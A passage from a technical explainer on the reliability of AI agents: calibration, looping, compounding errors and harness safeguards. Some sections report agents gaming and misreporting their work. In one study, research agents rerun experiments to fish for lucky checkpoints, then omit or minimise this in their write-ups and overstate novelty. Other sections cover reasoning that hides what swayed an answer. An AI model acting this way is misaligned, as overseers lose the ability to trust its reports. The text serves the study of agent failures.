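For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked agents to investigate the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers graded the results. According to R&D World, a trade publication, the main agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, a budget of $3,000 for model calls and open access to the web. A separate AI reviewer explicitly criticized their drafts and identified problems that the human researchers later raised as well.

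The agents responded to repeated negative reviews mostly by adding caveats. Both settled on a research direction within about ten hours and kept it. One stopped with 110 hours left. The authors rejected both papers, one of them strongly. Two papers are too few to estimate how often this happens, but lack of time or feedback cannot explain these failures. Reflexion assumes that a model will change its approach once it knows that something is wrong, which these agents did not do.

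### How well does stated confidence match success?

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Among all the answers to which it assigns a probability $p$, a share $p$ should be correct:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{stated confidence} = p) = p$$

A related property, discrimination, is whether an agent gives higher confidence to its correct answers than to its wrong ones. An agent can have either calibration or discrimination without the other. If it reports 99% confidence in every success and 95% in every failure, it discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated.

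Tools can make calibration worse. In OpenAI's 2025 tests on BrowseComp, its benchmark of hard-to-find facts, GPT-4o answered 0.6% of the questions correctly without web access and 1.9% with it. But its calibration error, the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from 69% to 82%, because browsing gave it more material to support its wrong answers.

In the same paper, the confidence reported by OpenAI's Deep Research agent was a poor estimate of its accuracy but a useful way to rank its answers. The agent attempted each question 64 times, and the researchers selected the answer in which it reported the most confidence. This method did better than a majority vote and clearly better than a single attempt.

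Later studies found the same overconfidence in longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after their work. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted success 77% of the time. Estimates made beforehand tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, although the difference was not always significant. Calibration was best when the researchers told the model to search for bugs instead of asking whether the work was correct.

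Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through a task. Models with reasoning training did no better than those without it. A rule that lets an agent continue whenever it reports 90% confidence would therefore stop it too rarely, unless developers first check its reports against its actual results.

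A model's internal activity may contain better information than its statements. Sun and colleagues found this for the decision to call a tool. In *The Cognitive Companion*, Khan and Khan (2026) trained a simple classifier to detect when Gemma 4 E4B, a small model from Google, was repeating itself, drifting off the subject or stuck. The classifier used the model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes while generating text.

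The best classifier ranked a failing step above a sound one 84% of the time. It was trained on only 35 examples with approximate labels, so the figure could change a great deal in a larger study. Khan and Khan also had the same model assess its three most recent steps. This helped with open-ended tasks but made little difference or did harm in more structured ones.

### Does the reasoning match what the agent does and reports?

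An agent's thoughts do not always explain its actions, although people who read them usually assume that they do. In the ALFWorld tests, Verma and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Instruct followed a thought with an invalid action 40% of the time, compared with about 80% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 90% for Claude Haiku. An invalid action does not prove that the agent departed from its thought, since the thought itself may have been wrong, but these models often failed to turn a plan into a workable step. Newer agents make fewer such errors, although agents that diagnose IT faults still abandon plans they have written.

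A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and selecting the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The questions involved no tools, so the results may not apply directly to agents. They do show that reasoning with nothing suspicious in it is only weak evidence that nothing suspicious affected the answer.

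In other cases, the agent's reasoning shows a problem that its report omits. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a better way of training models. Both struggled and began rerunning nearly identical experiments. Enough reruns will produce a good score by chance, and the transcripts show that both models recognised this. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well.

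Fable 5's final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measurements, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up omitted them. Both also exaggerated how new their methods were. Owen and Bye could not tell whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

Here the agents could tell that their results were unsound, so better self-criticism would not have solved the problem. The researchers found the problem by reading the transcripts, which customers of commercial models often cannot see in full.

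### Do models prefer their own work?

An agent that reviews its own answer is also judging text that it wrote. An early study of this problem, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked models to rate news summaries from 1 to 5. The researchers took the average of the five scores, weighted by the probability $p(k)$ that the model gave to each score $k$:

$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k \, p(k)$$

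They then compared the ratings of two summaries of the same article. If GPT-4 gave 3.0 to its own summary and 2.0 to one by Claude 2, its preference for its own was $3.0/(3.0+2.0) = 0.6$, where 0.5 would be neutral. GPT-4 was also considerably better at recognising its own summaries than two weaker models were at recognising theirs.

A score above 0.5 may only mean that GPT-4 wrote the better summary. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) discusses this and other explanations. A model may prefer text that seems familiar, or it may write and reward a style it considers good, without any preference for itself as such. But several studies still found a bias after controlling for the true quality of the answers.

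Greater ability does not seem to remove the bias. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased and sometimes more so.

The practical danger is that an agent accepts a poor draft and stops. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real work from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the institute sets for its employees, not even the two that lead its capabilities index. Having another model review the draft may only partly help, because the bias extends to models of the same family. A separate verifier that runs the code or looks up the record avoids this problem, because its result does not depend on who wrote the answer.

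## Why do agents repeat themselves, and what stops a loop?

An agent is in a loop when it keeps taking steps that bring it no closer to finishing. Suppose the agent on the full server is looking for a list of the backups' contents that doesn't exist. It may repeatedly try to open the same missing file, or keep rewording its search from "backup list" to "list of backups" to "backup index". The run will still end eventually if the program around the model has an effective limit.

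These three problems need different remedies. Repeated calls and reworded attempts come from the model's choices, so they appear only when the agent runs. A missing limit is a fault in ordinary code, which a programmer can find before anyone uses the agent.

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, give an exact definition of a repeated call. They describe each step by a pair

$$x_t = (\kappa(a_t), o_t)$$

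where $\kappa(a_t)$ is the tool call at step $t$, without differences in formatting, and $o_t$ is its result. Step $t$ is a looping action if $x_t = x_i$ for some earlier step $i$. Both the call and the result must match. An agent that checks the progress of a long copying job is therefore not looping if it gets a new figure each time.

### Why models repeat themselves

One proposed cause is that repetition makes further repetition more likely. Khan and Khan note that models give increasing probability to tokens they have recently generated, and this can build until the model produces the same text every time. The effect is best known in single words and sentences, but it may also apply to whole steps, since the model can copy earlier calls from its context.

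Training may also favour easy actions that make no progress. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) examines open reasoning models and an artificial task on a graph, and proposes two mechanisms. The first, risk aversion, arises when the step that makes progress is hard to learn. The model gives that step too little probability and is more likely to take an easy step back to an earlier point. If it picks the useful step with probability $p$ each time it reaches that point, independently of earlier choices, it needs $1/p$ attempts on average, which is two at 50% and 20 at 5%.

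The second mechanism is that a model's errors are correlated over time, so a model that has just made a mistake tends to make it again. In the graph task, raising the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choices more random, nearly eliminated the resulting loops. When the useful step was hard to learn, responses remained longer than necessary even at a high temperature, so the paper describes raising it as a stopgap.

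Tools can contribute to loops by returning the same result every time. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated mechanical puzzle with four moving parts and at most 20 steps. When a part does not move, the model gets the same description as before, so nothing new prompts it to try a different action. They then reversed some of the reported outcomes at random. With accurate reports, about 80% of attempts contained a repeated sequence of three or more actions, and the model solved the puzzle 23% of the time. With 40% of the outcomes reversed, loops were about a quarter less common and the success rate was 2.85 times as high.

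False information probably helped by breaking up the loops, although the experiment shows only that the two changes occurred together. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may respond differently.

An agent may also repeat a call because the record of it is missing from its history. Chen and colleagues prepared two versions of 300 histories from runs by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, one with the latest completed call and one without it. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the record was present and in 48.8% when it was missing. Summaries that replace a long history can leave out such records.

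Better record-keeping does not prevent every loop. A quarter of the runs with summaries repeated a call whose exact text was still in the context. Summaries that listed every action already tried did not help much, since 52% to 63% of those runs still contained a loop.

Some agents repeat work because they do not accept a result they already have. Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Context, Different Agents*, tested seven models on questions about files, databases and web pages. GPT-5.5 normally needed five to seven calls to answer which of four stock exchanges had the highest average market value among mining firms. When the harness replaced its history with a short working memory after every step, the model recorded the same answer by the ninth call and then spent about 300 more actions verifying it. In GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, 81% of repeated actions rechecked a value that was still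 in memory.

### How often agents loop

Published rates of looping vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report by AI safety institutes and other government bodies, uses the strictest definition. It counts a run as looping only if the agent called the same tool with identical arguments at least three times in a row. The tasks were security puzzles in which an agent must find a hidden piece of text. The report identifies the two open-source models only as E and F. It appeared in January 2026, so both date from 2025 or earlier.

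At the other extreme, *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) counts repeated actions instead of runs that contain them.

| Study | What counts as repetition | Model or agent | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seah and colleagues | Three or more identical calls in a row | Model F | 12.4% of runs |
| | | Model E | 28.9% of runs |
| Chen and colleagues | Any earlier call that returns the same result again | Qwen3-8B, full history | 29.0% of runs |
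| | | Qwen3-8B, summarised history | 57.3% of runs |
| Sourati and colleagues | Any identical action | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash | 28–29% of runs |
| Zenkri and Brock | A sequence of three or more actions that occurs twice | GPT-4o | About 80% of runs |
| *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* | Any repeated action | Two web agents | 19% and 21% of actions |

Newer and larger models seem to loop less, but they still loop. Sourati and colleagues describe repetition as a habit of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, but not of the leading models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026. However, all the models repeated themselves more when the harness condensed their history. On one set of tasks, 42% of GPT-5.5's runs reached 100 or more model calls with a condensed history, and none did with the full history. In Chen and colleagues' tests,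 Gemini 3.1 Pro looped least of three Gemini models with its full history, but its loop rate was 2.9 times as high in runs where the harness summarised that history.

Reworded loops are harder to count. Seah and colleagues compared the words in an agent's consecutive thoughts using the Jaccard similarity,

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is the number of words that two texts share, divided by the number of different words in both together. They called reasoning stagnant if the similarity exceeded 75%. This occurred in 3.6% of Model F's runs and 55.3% of Model E's. In one run, Model E announced that it was giving up at turn 71 and announced it again, for the same reason, at turn 72. The measure still misses an agent that expresses the same idea in mostly different words, so the true rates may be higher.

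Runs with loops also fail more often. Chen and colleagues found that, across six models with summarised histories, 59.5% of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4% of the others. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 48% and 12%. Hard tasks probably explain part of this gap, since they make both failure and repetition more likely.

### Programs with no effective limit

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, looked for the third problem, missing limits, in published code. Their program, IAL-Scan, searches for what they call infinite agentic loops. It analyses the source code without running the agent:

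1. It translates the code into a common description of model calls, tool calls, loops, stored messages and limits. This step requires a model of each of eight agent frameworks, because a framework setting can create a loop where the code contains no visible one.
2. It connects these parts in a graph and finds every cycle, meaning a path that can return to its starting point.
3. It keeps the cycles that a running agent can reach and that repeat something costly, such as a model call, or keep adding to the stored messages.
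4. It checks whether an effective limit covers the whole cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output does not count. A limit on an inner agent does not count either if an outer loop can keep restarting that agent.
5. GPT-5.5 then removes candidates that the code shows to be harmless.

One of the faults was in a virtual assistant that NVIDIA published as a template for developers. If the model returned an empty reply, the program added a message asking for a real output and called the model again. The program didn't limit the number of attempts, and each one made the context longer. In another project, LiteRAG, the program ignored parsing errors and kept asking the model for a plan until it got one it could parse.

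The researchers ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 public repositories containing 33 million lines of Python. Its first four steps produced 340 candidates, which GPT-5.5 reduced to 74. Two of the researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 68 faults in 47 projects. The other six candidates had a limit that was hard to find, such as the framework's default of three attempts. Retries without a limit accounted for 17 of the confirmed faults, tool calls for 16, and conversations between agents for 14.

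IAL-Scan also did better than Codex, a general coding agent. Hou and colleagues gave Codex up to three minutes for each of the 264 projects with candidates. Codex found 50 of the 68 faults but raised 140 alerts, and it ran out of time or failed on 75 projects.

The 47 projects are 0.7% of the total, but this is not the share of agents that loop in practice, because source code shows which paths a program can take and can't predict what the model will write. An agent with a limit of 50 steps passes the check even if its model wastes 45 of them on the same call. Hou and colleagues therefore left out loops in which the agent merely fails to make progress. A program with no limit, meanwhile, may never loop in practice because its model always returns a usable reply.

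The count also misses some faults of the kinds it covers. The researchers checked the extra alerts from Codex and from a simpler AI search, and found seven faults that IAL-Scan had missed. IAL-Scan's results vary between runs because GPT-5.5 does not always make the same judgments. Three runs on the same projects kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed faults.

### What a long loop costs

A loop becomes more expensive as it continues, because the harness resends the history at every step. If each step adds $k$ tokens, the model reads about $k$ tokens at the first step, $2k$ at the second and $nk$ at step $n$. The total is

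$$k(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the context, the model reads 1,275,000 tokens over a 50-step run, even though the final context has only 50,000. Over 100 steps, it reads about 5 million. If the agent gets stuck after step 10 and continues to step 50, the last 40 steps account for 96% of the tokens read. The fixed instructions and tool descriptions add to these totals because the harness resends them at each step.

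Caching makes most of this reading cheaper. The model's provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt and charges less when the next prompt begins with the same text. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) estimates that caching cuts the cost of the stored part by about 88%. Bui's coding agent, OpenDev, caches its fixed instructions. If a harness cached the whole history at the same discount, the 50-step run would cost about as much as 197,000 tokens at full price: the 50,000 new tokens plus 12% of the 1,225,000 reread ones.

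Caching does not shorten the context or stop the loop, and the total still grows with roughly the square of the number of steps. It also requires the beginning of the prompt to stay the same, so the harness loses much of the saving when it rewrites the history. Agents that run on a local model may have no cache. *RADAgent* (Guo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a genetics agent that reprocesses its full prompt at every turn.

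Shortening the history does not always save money. In Sourati and colleagues' tests, prompts grew to about three times their starting length with a condensed memory, compared with 14 times with the full history. But the model had to rewrite the condensed memory after every step, which more than doubled the text it produced and raised the cost per task by 20% to 80%.

### A repeat detector, step by step

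To catch identical calls, OpenDev's harness computes a hash of each call's tool name and arguments before running it. A hash is a short code that is always the same for the same text and almost certainly different for any other text. The harness keeps the hashes of the 20 most recent calls and counts how often each one occurs.

The table applies these rules to the agent trying to list the backups' contents. A and B stand for the hashes.

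| Call | Tool and arguments | Hash | Count | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the files in `/backups` | A | 1 | Runs the call |
| 2 | Read `/backups/contents.txt` | B | 1 | Runs the call; the file does not exist |
| 3 | Read `/backups/contents.txt` | B | 2 | Runs the call; the file does not exist |
| 4 | List the files in `/backups` | A | 2 | Runs the call |
| 5 | Read `/backups/contents.txt` | B | 3 | Skips the call and adds a warning to the context |
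| 6 | Read `/backups/contents.txt` | B | 4 | Pauses and asks the user whether to allow the call or break the loop |

If the user allows the call, the harness permits it once and then resumes checking. If the user breaks the loop, the harness adds guidance for the model and starts again. Bui added the pause because a model can continue despite a warning, but not while the harness is waiting.

The detector catches the loop even though another call interrupts it, whereas a rule that counts only consecutive calls would miss it. But the detector would miss a switch to reading `/backups/contents.md`, because that call would have a new hash and a count of one. It also misses any cycle of ten or more different calls, because no call can then occur three times among the last 20.

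It can also raise false alarms. An agent that regularly checks whether a long-running job has finished has a good reason to send the same call each time. Such cases are common. Chen and colleagues report that, before any special training, 29.9% of Qwen3-8B's repeated calls returned new information. OpenHands, another coding agent, avoids many of these false alarms by also comparing results. It reports that the agent is stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row.

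An agent that repeats an action and gets the same result isn't always stuck, since a job may correctly report "running" ten times before it finishes. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) also finds repetition in successful runs, so it treats a repeated action in the same state as a sign that the agent may need help, not as proof of failure.

### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | How it works | What it misses | Typical false alarm |
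|---|---|---|---|
| Step cap | Ends the run after a fixed number of steps | Everything the agent wastes before the limit | A long task that is going well |
| Repeat detection | Counts identical calls, sometimes with their results | Reworded attempts and long cycles | Polling |
| Progress test | Looks for new information or a change in the work | Changes that do not help, such as making and undoing an edit | A long period of reading or waiting |
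| Nudge | Adds a message telling the model to stop or try something else | Loops that continue despite the message | The same as for the test that triggers it |

A step cap is the only one of these that guarantees the run will end. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 20 to 50 steps as typical, and LangGraph, a popular framework, stops after 25 by default. The right number depends on the task, and raising it may only prolong a loop. Model E reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder security puzzles. When Seah and colleagues doubled the limit, the model's success rate hardly changed.

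Progress tests can catch reworded attempts, which repeat detection misses. The simplest version compares the last three outputs or file states and hands the run to a person if they are identical. *AgentLoop* (2026) proposes a broader test of whether another round of reasoning is likely to add anything to the context, and whether another tool call is likely to fill a gap in the evidence or resolve a conflict.

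Broader tests are more expensive and less certain, because they usually need a model to judge what counts as progress. When Khan and Khan had a model review the agent's recent steps, repetition fell by 52% to 62% on tasks prone to loops, and the reviews added about 11% to the computing cost. They ran each condition only three times.

The evidence on nudges comes from an equally small deployment. Guo and colleagues' genetics agent uses an open model with 30 billion parameters and divides its work into 16 stages. When the model repeats a call, the harness sends an instruction to stop using tools and write the final summary. This happened 14 times. The loop stopped in 12 cases and continued to the limit of 200 calls in the other two. With so few cases, the true success rate could plausibly be from 57% to 98%.

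Of the 12 stages in which the nudge stopped the loop, eight succeeded and four still failed. In a separate test with two simulated models, one programmed to obey the nudge stopped at the fourth turn, while one programmed to ignore it ran to the limit however many nudges it received. A harness that uses nudges therefore still needs a cap.

The loops this nudge addressed were also easier to fix than most. Guo and colleagues attribute them to the model failing to detect that it has finished, so it often needed only to stop. An agent stuck in the middle of a task has to find a different approach. Chen and colleagues tested a harness that blocked repeated calls and returned the earlier result instead. Qwen3-8B still proposed a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the block, and its success rate barely changed.

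### Training a model to leave a loop

Blocking the calls did not change the model's choices, so Chen and colleagues trained the model itself. Their method, DeLoop, uses examples from the agent's own runs in which it repeated a call and later did something different. Training on these pairs of actions makes the later action more likely than the repeated one in the same context. DeLoop needs no correct answers or human labels, because a program can identify every repeat.

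After training on 8,000 pairs, Qwen3-8B looped in 6.1% of runs with summarised histories, down from 57.3%, and its average steps per task fell from 15 to 4.7. But its success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%, so it mostly failed the same tasks in fewer steps. The larger Qwen3-32B's loop rate fell less, from 38.5% to 12.9%, but its success rate rose more, from 37.7% to 44.8%.

The results were weaker on unfamiliar tasks. A version of Qwen3-8B with broader training looped less in all four additional environments, but its success rate fell slightly in two of them. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, its loop rate fell from 96.5% to 83.5%, while its success rate fell from 3.5% to 1.5%. When a model cannot do the task, looping is more a symptom of failure than its cause, so stopping the loop saves money but someone else still has to do the task.

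## How does one early error spoil a long run?

In the disk example, the agent lost the customer's records because of one unchecked assumption at step 3, even though it carried out the later steps exactly as it intended. In a longer run, an agent has more chances to make such a mistake, and more steps can depend on it.

### The compounding formula

Let $p$ be the step accuracy, the probability that the agent carries out a single step correctly. Assume that $p$ is the same at every step, that an error at one step does not change the chance of an error at another, and that the agent never repairs an error. A run of $t$ steps then succeeds only if every step is correct, which has the probability

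$$p \times p \times \dots \times p = p^t$$

To find the length $H_s$ that the agent can reach with probability $s$, set $p^{H_s} = s$ and take logarithms of both sides. This gives $H_s \ln p = \ln s$, or

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Step accuracy | Success over 100 steps | Length reached 80% of the time | Length reached 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 4 steps | 14 steps |
| 99% | 36.6% | 22 steps | 69 steps |
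| 99%, with 80% of errors repaired | 81.9% | 111 steps | 346 steps |
| 99.9% | 90.5% | 223 steps | 693 steps |

The row with repairs assumes that errors can be corrected. If a check repairs a share $r$ of errors before the next step, the effective step accuracy is $p + (1-p)r$. With $p = 0.99$ and $r = 0.8$ this is 0.998, the same accuracy as a model that makes a fifth as many errors without a check. The calculation also assumes that the check never makes a correct step wrong, but models often do this when they review their own answers.

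Researchers have drawn both pessimistic and optimistic conclusions from the same formula. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" (autoregressive models generate one token at a time). Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) emphasized the optimistic side in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. When $p$ is close to 1, the 50% length is roughly $0.693/(1-p)$, so it doubles each time the error rate halves. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% therefore roughly doubles the length of task the agent can finish, even though the gain looks minor on a test of single steps.

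Real agents break all three assumptions, and the departures do not all make long runs less reliable.

### Accuracy falls during a run

Sinha and colleagues tested whether step accuracy stays constant. To measure how well a model carries out a plan, separately from how well it makes one, they gave it a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the words are "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31) and "doubt" (−64), the correct totals are 88, 57 and −7.

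The main test used seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which had to answer without written reasoning. All except the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them, so the difficulty was keeping track of the total while doing both.

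Sinha and colleagues also scored each update separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. This accuracy fell as the runs went on, possibly because the context grew longer or because it now contained the model's own mistakes.

To separate the effect of length from self-conditioning, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones in the same format. They chose what share of these would be wrong and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, which is the effect of length. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, and this additional fall is self-conditioning.

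Larger models handled long runs better. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse as the researchers added errors to it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models learn to produce likely continuations of their context, and after a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is likely.

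Self-conditioning makes recovery harder, but it cannot explain why the runs failed so early, since it begins only after the first error. Suppose an agent is 99% accurate per step until it makes a mistake halfway through a 100-step run. Over the remaining 50 steps, it will make about half an error on average if its accuracy stays at 99%, but about five errors if the mistake lowers its accuracy to 90%, leaving more to find and repair.

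### What reduces self-conditioning

Reasoning training removed the effect in this task. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may train a model to give the correct answer instead of the likely continuation. The software also deleted the model's earlier thoughts, so the model started each turn afresh, and its new thoughts did not refer back to its previous answers.

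Prompting a model to reason step by step did not have this benefit. Gemma3 models prompted this way still got worse as errors accumulated, even when the researchers wrote faulty reasoning to match each wrong answer. That condition is closer to the original ReAct design, which keeps earlier thoughts in the context.

Gemma3 12B also stayed accurate for longer when the harness kept only the most recent turns, and the shortest histories worked best. Shortening the history suits the running sum unusually well because the model needs only the latest total. An agent that diagnoses a server may need a detail from 40 steps ago. Chen and colleagues' tests of looping also showed that agents repeat far more work when a summary replaces their history.

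Asking the models to check their own work helped little. At each turn, the researchers told them to verify the previous total and, if necessary, recalculate the whole sum. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checking used so many tokens that they ran out of context sooner and then did worse. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and they sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the check itself. Taking a majority vote over several answers at each turn helped only slightly.

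Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions a model could do in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 did 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet did 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 120. All three models date from 2025 and have been replaced by newer ones, but the experiment with rewritten histories is still useful for testing whether a new model is affected by its own errors.

It is less certain whether self-conditioning matters as much in practical work. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs annotated by other researchers, and judged that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% in the simulated web shop and 48% in ALFWorld. They looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes, but agents can also do this for other reasons, such as an uninformative tool. They acknowledge that judging whether a step was correct is subjective in these tasks.

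### Later steps inherit wrong facts

An agent can also carry out a step perfectly and get a wrong result because an earlier step gave it a wrong starting point. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, a proposal for adding separate checks to ReAct-style agents, describe a clear case. The agent had to name the son of an Italian navigator. That navigator had explored an eastern coast for England, on the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The answer is Sebastian Cabot. The agent divided the question into four parts:

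| Part | Result |
|---|---|
| Find where Esparza was born | Guadalajara, Mexico (correct) |
| Find the navigator linked to that region | Giovanni Battista Caviglia (wrong) |
| Find who explored the east coast of the region in the previous result | James Cook (wrong) |
| Find the navigator named in the previous result | No answer; the agent searched until its budget ran out |

The third part of the plan concerned the coast of a region, but the second part had returned a person. The agent searched anyway and found an explorer of a different coast. Each completed part returned a result that was of the expected type and appeared in the source documents, so every check on a single step passed.

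The compounding formula can underestimate an agent's success rate when errors depend on one another. If 100 runs of 100 steps contain 100 errors in total, the average step accuracy is 99%. If those errors fall at random, about 37 runs contain none. If they come in groups of ten, because each first error causes nine more in the same run, 90 runs contain none. The average step accuracy is the same in both cases, so predicting how many runs will succeed also requires knowing how the errors cluster.

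### How often do agents recover?

The formula's remaining assumption is that an agent never recovers from an error. Afoud and Wu cite research that appears to support this, *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), and report "post-error recovery near 5%" for agents that choose one action at a time. That figure describes a much narrower situation than the citation suggests.

Wang and colleagues tested ways of answering questions by following links in a database of facts, for instance from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. They gave the agent a part of the database that always included a route to the answer. They defined an error as the first step that left every optimal route, and counted the agent as having recovered if it still reached the correct answer. The default model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

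| Method | How it chooses the next link | Average step of first error | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | Takes the link with the best immediate score | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| Beam search | Keeps the eight partial routes with the best scores so far | 2.0 | 11.4 |
| Lookahead | Simulates two steps ahead for each option | 2.8 | 22.4 |
| FLARE | Simulates whole routes, then revises the scores of the first links | 3.2 | 29.7 |

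The 5.4% is the measured average over three sets of questions (5.2%, 6.1% and 4.8%) for a small model using a rule that always takes the most attractive next link. Many of the questions needed only one to four links, which probably left little room to turn back. Wang and colleagues regard ReAct as a form of this short-sighted strategy because it does not simulate the consequences of an action before taking it. However, a ReAct-style agent can read a disappointing result and try something else.

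The study gives better evidence that the first choice matters. When the researchers forced a correct first step, all the methods they compared performed about equally well, but all of them failed when the forced first step looked good and led away from the answer.

Recovery at these rates changes the arithmetic only moderately. If $R$ is the chance that a run still succeeds after its first error, overall success is

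$$p^t + (1 - p^t)R$$

At 99% step accuracy over 100 steps, a recovery rate of 5.4% raises the success rate from 36.6% to 40.0%, and FLARE's recovery rate of 29.7% would raise it to 55.4%. However, FLARE requires the result of each action to be known in advance, which is easy in a database of facts but often impossible on a live server.

Agents recover far more often when they get a clear sign that a step has failed. In the software repairs that Shan and colleagues traced, the agent eventually got the failed command to work in about 70% of episodes. Those commands had returned an error message, whereas an agent that follows a plausible wrong link sees only another page of facts. Getting a command to work is also easier than rescuing a whole task, so the two rates are not directly comparable, and neither applies to agents in general.

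### Early beliefs and inconsistent runs

If an early choice decides the outcome, the same agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) studied this at IBM in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, using incidents from ITBench, a public benchmark of IT problems. Their ReAct-style agent, which ran on Codex, received saved alerts, logs and measurements from a faulty system and had to name the component that caused the trouble. It could write Python code to analyse the data.

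The researchers ran each incident several times and compared two measures. Pass@k counts an incident as solved if at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and Majority@k counts it only if most of them do. If each run on an incident succeeds independently with probability $q$, then for three runs

$$\text{Pass@3} = 1 - (1-q)^3, \qquad \text{Majority@3} = 3q^2(1-q) + q^3$$

At $q = 0.5$, the two measures are 87.5% and 50%. They would be equal if the agent always solved some incidents and never solved the others, so the gap between them shows how much its success depends on chance.

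The gap ranged from 14 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash to 32 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model, solved 89% of incidents at least once and 74% in most runs, but only 51% in every run. For a programming task with good tests, a high Pass@k may be enough, because a developer can keep sampling until a program passes. But an operator has to change a live system to test a diagnosis, and the change can make the incident worse.

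Jha and colleagues also report 13.81% for the best ReAct agent, which seems to contradict the 89%. That figure is recall on a single attempt, the share of true causes that the agent found in one run, but the difference in metric cannot explain so large a gap. The lower figure probably refers to an earlier agent, since Jha and colleagues state that their own ReAct agent outperformed the published ones.

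Most failures began with evidence the agent never retrieved. It often did not follow the connection from the failing component to the one responsible. The agent usually used evidence that was in its context, but once it had settled on a wrong explanation, it tended to keep that explanation even as contrary evidence arrived.

An experiment on the order of evidence supports this account. Researchers who knew the answers rearranged the investigation to lead from the symptoms to the cause, without adding any information. Majority@k improved by between 14% and 70%, depending on the model. This shows how much a bad order can hurt performance, but it isn't a remedy, because nobody can arrange the evidence this way in a real incident.

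Faulty checks were also closely associated with failure. With Gemini 3 Flash, 66% of failed runs included a check that wrongly approved the agent's work, compared with 14% of successful runs. Repeated steps were a much poorer sign of failure, since they occurred in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones.

### A program that directs the search

IBM's remedy, called EoG (Explanations over Graphs), takes the direction of the search away from the model. An ordinary program holds a map of the system's components and their connections, and the model assesses one component at a time:

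1. The program starts a list of components to examine, beginning with those that raised alerts.
2. It takes one from the list, collects its logs, measurements and connections, and passes them to the model with any messages from neighbouring components.
3. The model labels the component healthy, a symptom, an origin of the fault or undecided, and may suggest others to examine.
4. The program records the label. If the label has changed, the program informs the neighbouring components and puts them back on the list.
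5. The search ends when the list is empty or the budget runs out. The program then reports each origin that no other origin explains.

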